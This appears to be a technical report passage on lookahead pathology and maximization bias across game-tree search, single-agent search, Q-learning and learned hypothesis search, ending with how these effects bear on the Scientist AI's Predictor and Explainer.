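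The experiments used 500 games for each combination of critical rate, branching factor, evaluator and exploration constant c. The games were 50 moves long, and UCT ran for 10 to 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, UCT became less accurate with more iterations in every setting. At 0.9, this loss of accuracy was clearest when the branching factor and c were large. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. The results at a rate of 1 also held in games of 200 and 2,000 moves, and when the scores came from a program for the board game Othello.

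Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that UCT can become pathological when every score is exactly right. Their theorem applies to a critical rate of 1 and a search of N iterations with

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

With such a large c, UCT visits the tree almost evenly, level by level. A move's average then depends on the share of winning positions below it, and this share soon becomes nearly the same for good and bad moves.

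At a critical rate of 1, a winning move's lead in average value over a losing move shrinks quickly as the search deepens. Every complete level of the tree contains exactly one more winning position below the winning move than below the losing one. With two moves per turn, the first ten levels contain 1,023 positions below each move. The winning move has ten more wins among them, so its average is higher by only about 0.01. Nguyen and Ramanujan conclude that the choice approaches a random guess. The winning move does stay slightly ahead whenever the last level is complete, but a search usually stops partway through a level, and an uneven selection of positions there can easily outweigh such a small lead.

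The theorem requires an unrealistic amount of exploration. For 10,000 iterations, the exploration constant c would have to be at least 233,000, although scores are only between 0 and 1. In the experiments, however, pathology often appeared at much lower values of c, including in some runs with perfect scores. UCT showed little or no pathology on Pearl's game, but only fairly small boards could be tested because the whole game has to fit in memory.

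Minimax was also pathological in the critical win-loss games, most clearly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This fits the 2010 findings about local similarity, since neighboring positions differ more when most wrong moves lose the game. It fits the findings about granularity less well, because the evaluator had many distinct scores. The likely reason is that the evaluator draws its scores from the same two distributions at every depth, so unlike in Luštrek's model, a deeper search doesn't reach positions that are easier to judge.

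### Score error and the back-up rule

Minimax with perfect scores chooses correctly at any depth, so deeper search can harm it only if the scores contain errors. Deeper search can harm UCT even with perfect scores, because its averages include positions that a good player would never allow. The harm then comes entirely from the back-up rule and the way the search distributes its visits.

The back-up rule also contributes to pathology in minimax, which treats uncertain estimates as exact. Pearl proposed treating them as probabilities instead. If P(g) is the estimated probability that Max can force a win from position g, his product rule backs up the probabilities as follows:

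- P(g) = 1 − the product of (1 − P(g′)) over the next positions g′, if Max is to move
- P(g) = the product of P(g′) over the next positions g′, if Min is to move

If Max can choose between two positions that each have a 60% chance of being won, the product rule gives 1 − 0.4², or 84%, while minimax gives 60%. The product rule's value is higher because Max needs only one of the two positions to be a win. The rule assumes that the two chances are independent, which is true in Pearl's game if the probabilities are correct.

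Nau tested the rule in 1983, using the proportion of 1s on a board as a rough estimate of the probability of winning. The table shows the probability of a correct decision in Pearl's game with 13 moves left.

| Search depth | Minimax | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.616 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.622 |
| 7 | 0.581 | 0.628 |
| 9 | 0.570 | 0.637 |
| 11 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

The two columns should agree at depth 1, and the small difference there comes from simulation error. With the same evaluator, deeper search does harm under minimax but helps under the product rule. In incremental games, where the independence assumption is false, the product rule did about as well as minimax.

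Better individual decisions produced few extra wins. Nau tested the product rule against minimax in 3,200 ten-move games at each search depth, and the product rule never won more than 54.0% of them. A player can benefit from an opponent's mistake only by continuing to play well afterward. At depth 6, where the product rule did best, it chose a correct move 68.4% of the time with ten moves left, compared with 65.0% for minimax. With seven or fewer moves left, both searches reached the end of the game, so both rules produced perfect play.

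Chi and Nau, in *Comparison of the Minimax and Product Back-up Rules*, looked for a way to predict which rule would do better. They defined the rate of heuristic flaw as the probability that, of two random positions at the same depth, the one with the higher score is lost and the other is won. If this rate is zero, minimax plays perfectly, but the product rule can still go wrong. For example, one of Max's moves might allow two replies, both wins for Max scored at 0.6, while another allows a win scored at 0.95 and a loss scored at 0.4. Minimax uses the lowest score after each move, so it correctly prefers the first move, by 0.6 to 0.4, whereas the product rule multiplies the scores and prefers the second, by 0.38 to 0.36.

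They expected the product rule to do better as the rate of flaw rose, and tested this in a small version of kalah. They used four evaluators and played 2,000 games with each.

| Rate of heuristic flaw | Games won by the product rule |
|---|---|
| 0.077 | 51.2% |
| 0.080 | 53.6% |
| 0.112 | 55.5% |
| 0.135 | 63.4% |

In Othello, minimax won 82.8% of games against the product rule with a strong evaluator and 63.1% with a weak one. A high rate of flaw doesn't always favor the product rule, though. In Pearl's game, a completely random evaluator has a high rate of flaw, but neither rule has an advantage because both play at random. Chi and Nau point out that spotting traps always lowers the rate of flaw, and that similarity between neighboring positions generally does. Nau's and Pearl's explanations for the success of chess programs are therefore closer to each other than they first appeared.

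Error-minimizing minimax, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2009, keeps the win-or-loss values of minimax but also estimates how likely each is to be wrong. At every position, the program compares the search result with the evaluator's direct score and uses the one with the lower estimated error. It can therefore use a deeper search in one part of the tree and rely on the direct score in another.

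For example, suppose the evaluator has a 10% error rate and Max has two moves, each with two possible replies. After the first move, both replies look like wins for Max. The backed-up value is a win with an error of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The direct score is also a win but has an error of only 10%, so the program uses the direct score. After the second move, one reply looks like a win for Max and the other like a loss. The backed-up value is a loss with an error of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so the program keeps it. The position before Max moves then looks like a win for Max. This estimate is wrong only if the first value is wrong and the second is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.91, or 9.1%. With backed-up values throughout, the probability of error would be 17.3%.

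Zuckerman and colleagues tested this method on 5,000 games of Pearl's type, with 11 moves and an evaluator that was wrong 20% of the time. At depth 7, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. Its accuracy fell slightly between depths 7 and 9, which they attribute to the program misjudging what kind of position it was in. In the 2009 experiments, the product rule became pathological with this kind of evaluator, but slightly outperformed the new method when the evaluator counted the 1s. The new method also beat minimax at every depth tested in a simplified version of kalah, although the researchers chose its assumed error rate of 0.2 by trial and error.

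The method's error estimates assume that mistakes are independent, but an evaluator that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow it. Both alternatives are also slower than ordinary minimax, which uses alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that can't affect the result. No comparable shortcut existed for the product rule when Chi and Nau wrote, and they argue that none could skip as much. Error-minimizing minimax has to visit branches that alpha-beta would skip, because it needs to estimate their errors. Most of these experiments compared searches of equal depth, but in equal time minimax could search deeper, which would be an advantage in any game where deeper search helps.

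## Lookahead without an opponent

Minimax alternates between taking maximums, which biases noisy scores upward, and taking minimums, which biases them downward. A search for the most plausible hypothesis has no opponent, so it takes a maximum at every level, and each one biases the scores upward. Puzzles, route planning and other problems that one agent solves alone have the same structure, which computer scientists call single-agent search.

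In *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Korf adapted depth-limited lookahead from two-player games to problems without an opponent. The program commits to a move after each search and then searches again. Korf proved that on a tree this method makes the best local decisions given the available estimates. The proof does not cover how errors in those estimates affect the decisions.

### How the overestimate grows with depth

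Suppose each state of the problem has b options and the search looks d steps ahead. It reaches bᵈ leaves, which are the states at the end of the search, and the evaluator scores each one with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ. The highest of several maxima is simply the highest score overall, so the value that arrives at the root is the maximum of all bᵈ scores. Everything about picking the top of n options therefore applies, with n = bᵈ. If the leaves all have the same true value μ, the upper limit of σ√(2 ln n) becomes

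E[V_root − μ] ≤ σ√(2 ln bᵈ) = σ√(2d ln b)

The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth, but the overestimate grows roughly as the square root of depth. With ten options at each step, the overestimate rises from 1.54σ at depth 1 to 4.86σ at depth 6.

An inflated root value needn't lead to a wrong choice. Each of the root's branches has the same number of leaves, bᵈ⁻¹, so in this model their values are inflated equally on average. More leaves can even improve the choice, because the highest of many scores varies less than a single score. Suppose there are two branches, and every leaf in the better one is worth σ more than every leaf in the other. The search picks the better branch 76% of the time with one leaf per branch, about 89% with ten, and about 95% with a hundred, although with a hundred the winning score is about 2.5σ too high.

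Luštrek (2007), in *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, found the same pattern in a tree where the program minimizes cost at every level. Each node had two options whose true costs differed by 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. As the search went deeper, the root's estimated value became less accurate, but the choice of move improved.

### Branches of unequal size

Real trees rarely divide so evenly. Suppose one branch offers ten options at each of three steps, for 1,000 leaves, and another offers ten options at the first step and no choice after that, for 10 leaves. If all the leaves are equally good, the highest score is on average 3.24σ too high in the larger branch and 1.54σ too high in the smaller one, which gives the larger branch an average advantage of 1.7σ.

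If every leaf in the smaller branch is worth σ more than every leaf in the larger one, a search that scores a single leaf from each branch chooses wrongly 24% of the time, while the full search chooses wrongly about 85% of the time. If the two branches continue to offer different numbers of options at each step, the larger branch's head start grows roughly in proportion to √d. Lookahead pathology can therefore occur without an opponent, even when the evaluator is unbiased and equally noisy everywhere.

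Choosing a larger branch can still be right. If the true values of the leaves are independent draws from one distribution, a branch with more leaves is more likely to contain an excellent one, and the agent can go there. When the true values vary as much as the noise does, the top-scored of 1,000 leaves is worth about 2.3σ more than an average leaf, and the top-scored of 10 about 1.1σ more. Half of the larger branch's lead in score is then real, and taking the highest score is still the best policy. Extra leaves do harm when the leaves within a branch have similar true values, because they then add chances of a large error without adding better options. Local similarity therefore makes unequal branches more dangerous here, although it protects minimax.

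The remedy is to shrink each score toward the mean of its own branch instead of a single mean for the whole tree. In the example, where all the leaves in a branch are equally good, this amounts to comparing the branches' average scores, which picks the better branch about 99.9% of the time.

### Pathology in small trees

*Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) first demonstrated the effect without an opponent. The search tree had two levels and two options at each node. The program chose the lowest estimated cost, so the optimizer's curse appeared as an underestimate. The better move led to a true cost of 1 and the other to a true cost of 1.02. The evaluator gave each node a random cost between its parent's estimate and the node's true cost.

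This evaluator is admissible, meaning it never overestimates a cost, and consistent, meaning the estimated total cost never falls along a path. Programmers usually want both properties. Even so, Luštrek's *Pathology in Single-Agent Search* reports that the program picked the wrong move 46.1% of the time at depth 1 and 48.6% at depth 2.

Luštrek's explanation is that the minimum of two estimates is especially low when the two are close together, because either one can then supply an unusually low value. The worse move led to two leaves with almost the same cost, while the better move's leaves were further apart, so the bias favored the worse move. When Luštrek raised the cost of the better move's higher-cost leaf to 3, the error rate at depth 2 rose to 50.7%, worse than chance. When he instead set the cost of the worse move's second leaf to 3, the error rate fell to 39.1%.

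He then generated 100,000 random trees of the same shape, with 100 sets of estimates for each, and compared several kinds of evaluator. Consistency did the most to prevent pathology. Admissibility helped only when the evaluator was also consistent and its errors were roughly normally distributed.

*Analysis of a Single-Agent Search* (Tavčar, 2012) tested larger trees with a maximum taken at every level, using 10,000 trees for each setting. The same factors mattered as in minimax, and local similarity had the largest effect.

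Low granularity causes a different problem here, because repeated maximization pushes scores to the top of the scale, while minimax squeezes them toward the middle. If an evaluator has ten equally common scores, a branch with 64 leaves contains at least one top score 99.9% of the time, so almost all the branches tie. Tavčar had to make the top score rare enough that it would reach the root of at most half the trees.

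Granularity also matters in the 8-puzzle, where the goal is to put the tiles in order in as few moves as possible. Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams, in *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, compared searches of depth 1 and depth 5 over all 181,440 solvable positions. The deeper search made more wrong moves when the evaluator had fewer than about ten possible values, and fewer wrong moves when it had more.

### Path-finding on game maps

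In many computer games, the program has only a few milliseconds to plan routes around obstacles for dozens of characters at once. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, studied an algorithm for this called LRTS. It searches d steps in every direction and estimates the remaining distance to the goal from each location at the edge of the search, initially as if there were no obstacles. The character walks to the edge location where the distance to get there plus the estimated remaining distance is lowest, and the algorithm searches again from there. After each search, the algorithm raises its estimate for the starting location if the search showed it was too low. These updates eventually get the character out of dead ends.

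They ran 1,000 problems on five maps from commercial games, at depths from 1 to 10. In more than 60% of the problems, at least one increase in depth made the route longer. The averages were also worse at every greater depth than at depth 1:

| Search depth | Average route length | Locations examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 226.4 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 227.4 | 87.0 |
| 8 | 199.6 | 126.4 |
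| 10 | 187.0 | 146.3 |

Choosing the best depth separately for each problem would have reduced the average length to 107.9.

In a later experiment in *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko used only long routes, with true distances between 90 and 100, and found pathology in more than 90% of the problems. This figure includes every problem where even one of the nine increases in depth did harm, so it is less alarming than it sounds. In a summary of his work, Luštrek calls the pathology on these maps common but not very strong.

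Most of the pathology comes from the algorithm rather than from the maps. When the researchers placed the character at random locations and asked only for the next move, an extra step of lookahead turned a right move into a wrong one at 3.9% of locations. When they averaged the errors over as many random locations as a normal route visits, 16.9% of problems were pathological, compared with 93.7% when the character walked the whole route.

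Learning explains part of the difference. A character that searches less deeply encounters more of its own earlier corrections, so shallow searches benefit more from them. Measuring the errors without these corrections reduced the share of pathological problems to 70.4%. The algorithm also searches only once every d moves, so a deep search commits the character to a long stretch of route. Searching after every move reduced the share to 34.7% and made the routes 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1, but required about ten times as much computation per move at depth 10.

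A program can avoid much of the harm by varying its search depth by location. On one map with 8,743 locations, Luštrek and Bulitko calculated the best depth for each location in advance and let the character look it up before each search. The average route fell from 253.2 with the best fixed depth to 113.3. Storing one depth for each of 58 areas, which takes far less preparation, still reduced it to 169.3.

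### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

The evaluator on the game maps ignores obstacles, so it is optimistic, meaning that it never overestimates a distance. Luštrek and Bulitko argue that this makes deeper search riskier, because the search favors low estimates and so tends to pick locations whose distance the evaluator has badly underestimated. A deeper search finds more of these locations. With a pessimistic evaluator, which never underestimates a distance, the lowest estimates tend to be the accurate ones.

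The lowest estimate can be much further off when the evaluator underestimates distances than when it overestimates them. Suppose 100 locations are equally far from the goal, and the size of each error is the absolute value of a standard normal draw. The estimates are then off by about 0.8 on average. The lowest estimate is about 2.7 too low on average if the evaluator subtracts the errors from the true distances, but only about 0.01 too high if it adds them.

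Sadikov and Bratko had reported that pessimistic evaluators did better than optimistic ones of equal quality in the 8-puzzle. Piltaver and colleagues repeated the test. They calculated the exact number of moves needed from every solvable position, then added or subtracted random errors about as large as those of a standard 8-puzzle evaluator. Pessimistic estimates caused the least pathology and optimistic ones the most, with both normal and uniform noise. Estimates with errors in both directions fell in between. Tavčar found the same order in randomly generated mazes.

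The results on the game maps were less clear. Luštrek and Bulitko reversed every error, so that an estimate 5 too low became 5 too high. The share of problems with pathological route lengths fell only from 92.8% to 86.2%, and the share in which at least four of the nine increases in depth did harm rose from 18% to 55%. Yet the routes were nearly optimal, and 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than before. Even a trivial difference in length counts as pathology, so these counts are a poor measure of route quality when all the routes are nearly optimal. The reversed evaluator is also useful only for testing, because building it requires the true distances.

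These findings conflict with Luštrek's earlier experiments on random trees, in which optimistic estimates sometimes helped and never did much harm. He wrote in his 2007 thesis that he couldn't explain the conflict. Consistency, which had helped most in the random trees, didn't help on the maps either. A form of learning that kept the estimates consistent left 93.3% of problems pathological.

Another approach is to represent the uncertainty directly. The search algorithm Nancy keeps a belief about the remaining cost instead of a single estimate. *Beliefs We Can Believe in* (Fickert, Gu and colleagues, 2020) bases those beliefs on data instead of assumptions.

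### Repeated maximization in Q-learning

The same bias appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. This value is an estimate of the total future reward. After each action, the program sees the immediate reward r and the next state s′, and it updates the estimate:

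Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taken over the actions a′ available in s′

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, each value depends on a maximum over the next state's values, which depend on further maxima, even though the algorithm builds no search tree.

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network or another approximation stores the values, and its estimates contain errors. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these errors produce overestimates even if they average zero. Suppose the next state has n equally good actions, and the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The highest of the n errors averages

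c = ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

so the updated value is too high by γc on average. With five actions, c is two thirds of ε.

The overestimate then enters the updates of earlier states. In the tree search, only the leaves had errors, and the bias grew with the square root of depth. Here the approximation adds new errors at every step, so the biases add up. If every state has n equally good actions, the bias B stops growing when B = γ(B + c), which gives

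B = γc / (1 − γ)

With five actions and ε = 0.1, the bias is 0.6 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 6.6 for a discount factor of 0.99. Thrun and Schwartz saw errors of this size in a simulated robot that had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. One type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

The bias can change the program's choices because it varies from state to state. It is largest when all the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action leads by more than 2ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, one state has ten actions worth 0.50 each, and another has one action worth 0.55 and nine that are much worse. The first state appears to be worth 0.58 and the second 0.55, so the program chooses the worse state. Thrun and Schwartz expect more overestimation in navigation, where many movements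 are about equally good, than in games, where good moves are usually few.

Smaller errors can cause failure on longer paths. Discounting gives neighboring states on a long path almost the same value, so a small overestimate can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated when this would happen if the program had learned every value on the path correctly except the first. With five actions and a path of 10 steps, they expect Q-learning to fail if ε exceeds 0.065. With 60 steps, the limit is 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. In the robot experiment, even the most successful method failed completely with a discount factor of 0.98.

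### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning, which dates from 2010, applies the idea of a fresh estimate of the winner to every update. It keeps two sets of values, Qᴬ and Qᴮ, and each update changes only one of them. To update Qᴬ, the program finds the action a* with the highest Qᴬ in the next state but takes its value from Qᴮ:

Qᴬ(s, a) ← r + γ × Qᴮ(s′, a*)

If the two sets have independent errors that average zero, Qᴮ gives an unbiased estimate of the value of a*. But a* isn't always the best action, so the result tends to underestimate the best action's value. For example, if two actions are worth 0 and 1 and the errors are standard normal, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20 and the double estimate averages 0.76. If both actions are worth the same, the double estimate is right on average.

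Double Q-learning with a table of values still converges to the best policy, and it does well in some problems where ordinary Q-learning does badly. A version for deep neural networks, Double DQN, led to much better play in several games. It chooses an action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy of that network, so the two sets of errors aren't fully independent. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive and liable to persist throughout training.

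The method in *Maxmin Q-learning* keeps several estimates for each action, takes the lowest for each, and then takes the maximum over the actions. With two equally good actions, two estimates for each and standard normal errors, this turns an overestimate of 0.56 into an underestimate of 0.10. More estimates per action would lower the value further, so a programmer has to tune their number to the problem.

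## How both effects carry over to a network that searches over hypotheses

In a search over hypotheses, the evaluator is a neural network that estimates posterior probabilities. Smith and Winkler wrote about analysts' estimates and Nau about game positions, and not all of their assumptions hold for this network. Few experiments directly test whether the two effects carry over, so most of the answer must be inferred from earlier results and calculations with made-up numbers.

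### From options to hypotheses

For a hypothesis h and data D, the quantities in the optimizer's curse become:

- true value: μ = log p(h | D), the logarithm of the exact posterior
- estimate: V = log q(h | D), the logarithm of the network's plausibility score
- score error: V − μ = log(q / p)

These are natural logarithms, measured in nats, so an error of 1 nat means the network overrates the hypothesis by a factor of about 2.7. If a search builds theories piece by piece, its depth is the number of pieces it adds before choosing.

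Informative data can make the errors harmless. If log posteriors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 nats and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the shrinkage weight w is 0.99, and the top score is an excellent guide. The errors matter most when many hypotheses explain the data about equally well. If a thousand did, with independent, normal errors as large as those Potash measured in language models, the winner would be overrated by a factor of about 4 with his most accurate model and about 19 with his least accurate. This is a rough extrapolation, because his questions had only a handful of possible causes.

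### A small training loss doesn't protect the maximum

Suppose that 100 hypotheses each have a posterior of 0.01. The network gives each of them 0.0098 and gives 0.02 to one more hypothesis, which the data have all but ruled out. The divergence of the network's distribution from the exact posterior is

100 × 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0098) = ln(1 / 0.98) ≈ 0.02 nats

Training that minimizes this divergence can barely reduce it further. Yet a search over the whole list returns the false hypothesis every time, while a program that samples one hypothesis in proportion to the scores returns it only 2% of the time. Generative flow networks sample this way. *Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems* (2026) contrasts them with methods that return a single optimum, because the networks also sometimes propose lower-scoring alternatives.

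Many searches combine the two methods by drawing n hypotheses from the network and keeping the one with the highest score. The false hypothesis is among them with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the search keeps it whenever it is drawn.

| Hypotheses drawn | Chance of returning the false one | Average posterior of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.0082 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.0013 |
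| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

More computation makes the result worse, which fits the definition of lookahead pathology even though the search has no tree.

The more widely the posterior is spread, the less loss it takes to mislead the search. With N equally plausible hypotheses, a false one can tie with all of them at a divergence of ln(1 + 1/N), or about 1/N. That is 0.01 nats for a hundred hypotheses and a millionth of a nat for a million. If a single hypothesis holds 90% of the posterior, a false one can tie with it only if the divergence is at least 0.9 × ln 2, or 0.62 nats. A low loss therefore protects the search when the data clearly favor one hypothesis, but gives little protection when many remain plausible.

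The network's errors can affect a sampler only to a limited extent. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the network gives to any set of hypotheses differs from the exact probability by at most the square root of half the divergence. In the example, this limit is 0.10 and the largest actual difference is 0.02.

The accuracy results for the Scientist AI don't rule out overestimation at the maximum either. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues count an answer as a failure at level ρ if the Predictor's probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same extreme. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare if the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive. The network in the example has no such failure on any of its 101 hypotheses, at any ρ, because it is never confident that a false hypothesis is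 true.

Its answers are also all within 0.02 of the posterior. If every score is within δ of the exact posterior, k is the chosen hypothesis and m the best one, then

p(k) ≥ q(k) − δ ≥ q(m) − δ ≥ p(m) − 2δ

This guarantees nothing if the best hypothesis has a posterior below 2δ, which is 0.04 here. A detailed theory of a complicated subject will often have a much smaller posterior. A Predictor could therefore answer single questions very well and still be a poor guide in a search for the best theory. This is an inference, and it doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns single answers.

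### Bias, shared errors and unequal noise

Smith and Winkler's theorem assumes that estimates are unbiased over repetitions of the analysis. For a network, repeating the analysis would mean retraining it from a new random start on newly simulated data. The estimates may still be biased when averaged over these repetitions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* points out that methods to prevent overfitting push estimates toward zero wherever data are sparse, and this would happen in every repetition.

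There is a more useful way to look at bias, which is to average the score error over hypotheses instead of over repetitions. The result depends on the weights:

- weighted by the exact posterior: Σ p × log(q / p), which is never positive
- weighted by the network's own scores: Σ q × log(q / p), which is never negative

Both sums are Kullback–Leibler divergences, the first with a minus sign, so on average the network underrates the hypotheses that are really plausible and overrates the ones it would propose. If the false hypothesis in the example has a posterior of one in a million, the two averages are −0.02 and +0.18 nats, while the error of the top-scored hypothesis is +9.9 nats. Some overestimation therefore enters when the network draws its candidates, before the search compares them. This holds for any imperfect network whose probabilities add up to 1, even if its errors aren't random.

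Independent errors are an even less realistic assumption. The theorem holds without independence, but the usual figures for how the overestimate grows with n assume it. A network that overrates one theory about a faulty pressure sensor will probably overrate similar theories, because it processes them in similar ways. Suppose a thousand equally plausible candidates belong to ten families, and the members of each family share the same error. With errors of standard deviation σ, the winner is then overrated by only 1.54σ on average, as with ten options, instead of the 3.24σ expected from a thousand independent errors. But the runners-up will come from the same overrated family. A user who sees a hundred similar explanations at the top of the list might take their agreement as confirmation, even though they all share the same error.

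The same theory can also enter the search many times. Bengio and colleagues note that many different programs can describe one causal model, and that a system has to learn which of them are equivalent. If a theory has ten wordings with independent errors of 0.5 nats, its best score is 0.77 nats too high on average, a 2.2-fold advantage over an equally plausible theory with one wording. The advantage is smaller if the errors carry over from one wording to another, as Potash's results suggest they often do.

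The noise is also unlikely to be equal across hypotheses. A network makes larger errors on hypotheses unlike those in its training data, so these can win by luck, like the noisy boxes of coins. The errors are also biased. According to the 2025 paper's argument about quantum physics and chemistry, theories that take a lot of computation to apply tend to score too low, so a search may pass over a correct theory in favor of one that needs less computation.

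Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested. A search is more likely than a single question to hit such a query, just as a longer search was more likely to include a defective candidate.

### Unfinished theories as positions in a tree

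A network can build a theory step by step instead of proposing it whole. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes generative flow networks, which build objects through a sequence of random steps. In the factory, the first piece of a theory might be that the pump is broken, the second that a seal has worn out, and the third that someone fitted the wrong type. Each unfinished theory is a node of a tree, and the possible next pieces are its branches.

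An unfinished theory can reasonably be scored by the total posterior of all its completions, which is the probability that the pieces so far are true, or by the posterior of its best completion. Suppose one first piece leads to a single theory with a posterior of 0.30, and another leads to ten theories with 0.07 each, or 0.70 in total. A search that follows the more probable first piece ends with a theory at 0.07 and misses the one at 0.30, even though every score is exact. Deeper search with UCT can fail similarly because it averages over positions that a good player would avoid. A search over theories, though, could stop after the first piece. If the user only needs to know whether the pump is broken, the more probable first piece is the better answer.

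When scores are imperfect, errors build up along the path. The log score of a finished theory is the sum of the log scores of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. Suppose every step offers ten equally plausible pieces, and each log score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Taking the top-scored piece then overestimates its log score by about 0.15 nats on average. After ten steps, the theory is overrated by about 1.5 nats, a factor of almost 5. As in Q-learning, new errors enter at every step, so the overestimate grows in proportion to depth rather than to its square root.

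The results of Beal and Nau don't carry over directly, since they depend on alternating maximums and minimums. The factors behind them still matter, but some work differently:

- **Branching.** The number of possible next statements in ordinary language is enormous, and it varies from one line of explanation to another. A vague idea with many variants gets more chances of a lucky score than a precise one with few.
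- **Local similarity.** Theories that share most of their pieces often have similar posteriors, although one added piece can contradict the data and ruin a theory, like a trap in chess. As in other searches without an opponent, similarity makes branches of unequal size more dangerous.
- **Granularity.** The Predictor in the 2026 paper returns a probability with a fixed number of binary digits. With 16 digits, the smallest step is 1/65,536, so theories with posteriors of one in a million and one in a billion would get the same score. Scoring each piece separately avoids most of these ties, but then the errors add up.

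The evaluator's accuracy near the end of the search also matters. The program can compare a finished theory's predictions with the data, but the merit of an unfinished theory depends on pieces that haven't been chosen yet. If the search discards the right theory early because of a bad score, an exact check at the end can't bring it back.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this kind of loss in a search over unfinished solutions to mathematics problems. Two small language models, released in 2023 and 2024, wrote the solutions step by step. At each step, the search generated several continuations and kept those that a learned evaluator scored highest. One type of evaluator estimated the chance that an unfinished solution would lead to the right answer, and another judged whether each step was correct. Yu and colleagues compared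 the search with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the final solutions was right.

The table shows the search's lead over independent draws, in percentage points, for one of the models and the first type of evaluator. Level 1 problems are the easiest.

| Problems | Lead with 1 final solution | Lead with 32 final solutions |
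|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, after training only on levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search solved more problems as it kept more solutions, but independent draws improved faster. A second experiment comes closer to lookahead pathology. When the search generated more continuations at each step but still kept only eight, it solved no more problems, and sometimes fewer.

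In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues examined, the evaluator at some step rejected every continuation that could have led to the right answer. They blame the evaluator for the whole pattern, but some of the gap may arise because solutions that survive such a search often share their opening steps and so vary less than independent solutions.

Relying less on the top score helped. When the program chose continuations at random, with better odds for higher scores, a good one survived 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often. Completing each unfinished solution once and having the same evaluator score the finished version also helped, by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which fits the idea that finished work is easier to judge.

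### When only the prior or the choice of candidates is learned

For some hypotheses, a program can compute the likelihood exactly. A simulator of the factory machine might give the probability of the inspection log for every combination of broken parts. If the network supplies only the prior, its error on each hypothesis stays the same as the evidence grows.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the rate at which independent observations favor the true theory over a rival. The logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to the rival's starts at the logarithm of the ratio of their priors, and each observation raises it, on average, by the divergence between the two theories' predictions. If a search covers a million rivals, and the network's errors in their log priors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of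 1 nat, the most overrated rival has an advantage of about 4.9 nats. If each observation favors the truth by 0.1 nats, about 49 observations cancel that advantage.

But suppose the network also estimates the likelihood, and overrates the rival's fit by 0.15 nats per observation. The error then grows faster than the evidence, so more data puts the rival further ahead. Even exact likelihoods can't separate two theories that predict the same observations, so an error in the prior between them is permanent. Exact likelihoods are also rarely available for unfinished theories, because they require a sum over all the ways the theory could be completed.

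If the prior and the likelihood are both exact, and the network only suggests which hypotheses to try, neither effect can occur in a search over complete hypotheses. The search returns the best candidate it has reached, so trying more candidates can't make the result worse. The search can still miss the best hypothesis if the network rarely suggests it. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suggesting it, the search misses it 37% of the time after 1,000 draws and 5% of the time after 3,000. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains why a network might rarely suggest a good hypothesis. Plausible hypotheses can lie in small, widely separated regions, so the network has to predict where the undiscovered ones are from the pattern of those it has found.

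*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a network to sample lines of reasoning that connect a question to an answer, each in proportion to the probability that a language model gives to the question, reasoning and answer together. The program can calculate this probability exactly, but it is still a learned judgment, so if the language model overrates a bad argument, even a perfect sampler will sample that argument too often.

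A computable score also allows a different training loss. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) uses the squared logarithm of a ratio between the network's probability and the target score, averaged over the construction paths that training visits. The false hypothesis with an error of 9.9 nats would add about 98 to this loss on each visit, although it hardly affected the divergence. The network's distribution is guaranteed to match the target only if the loss is zero on every path, including those training never visited.

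### How the Scientist AI averages over explanations

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't return the best explanation it finds. When it uses the Explainer to answer a query, it goes through four steps:

1. The Explainer samples a small set of statements relevant to the query. It may add a structure that specifies which of them depend on which.
2. The Predictor gives the probability of each statement, and the system draws "true" or "false" accordingly.
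3. The Predictor gives the probability of the answer, given those truth values.
4. The system repeats this with other samples and returns the average.

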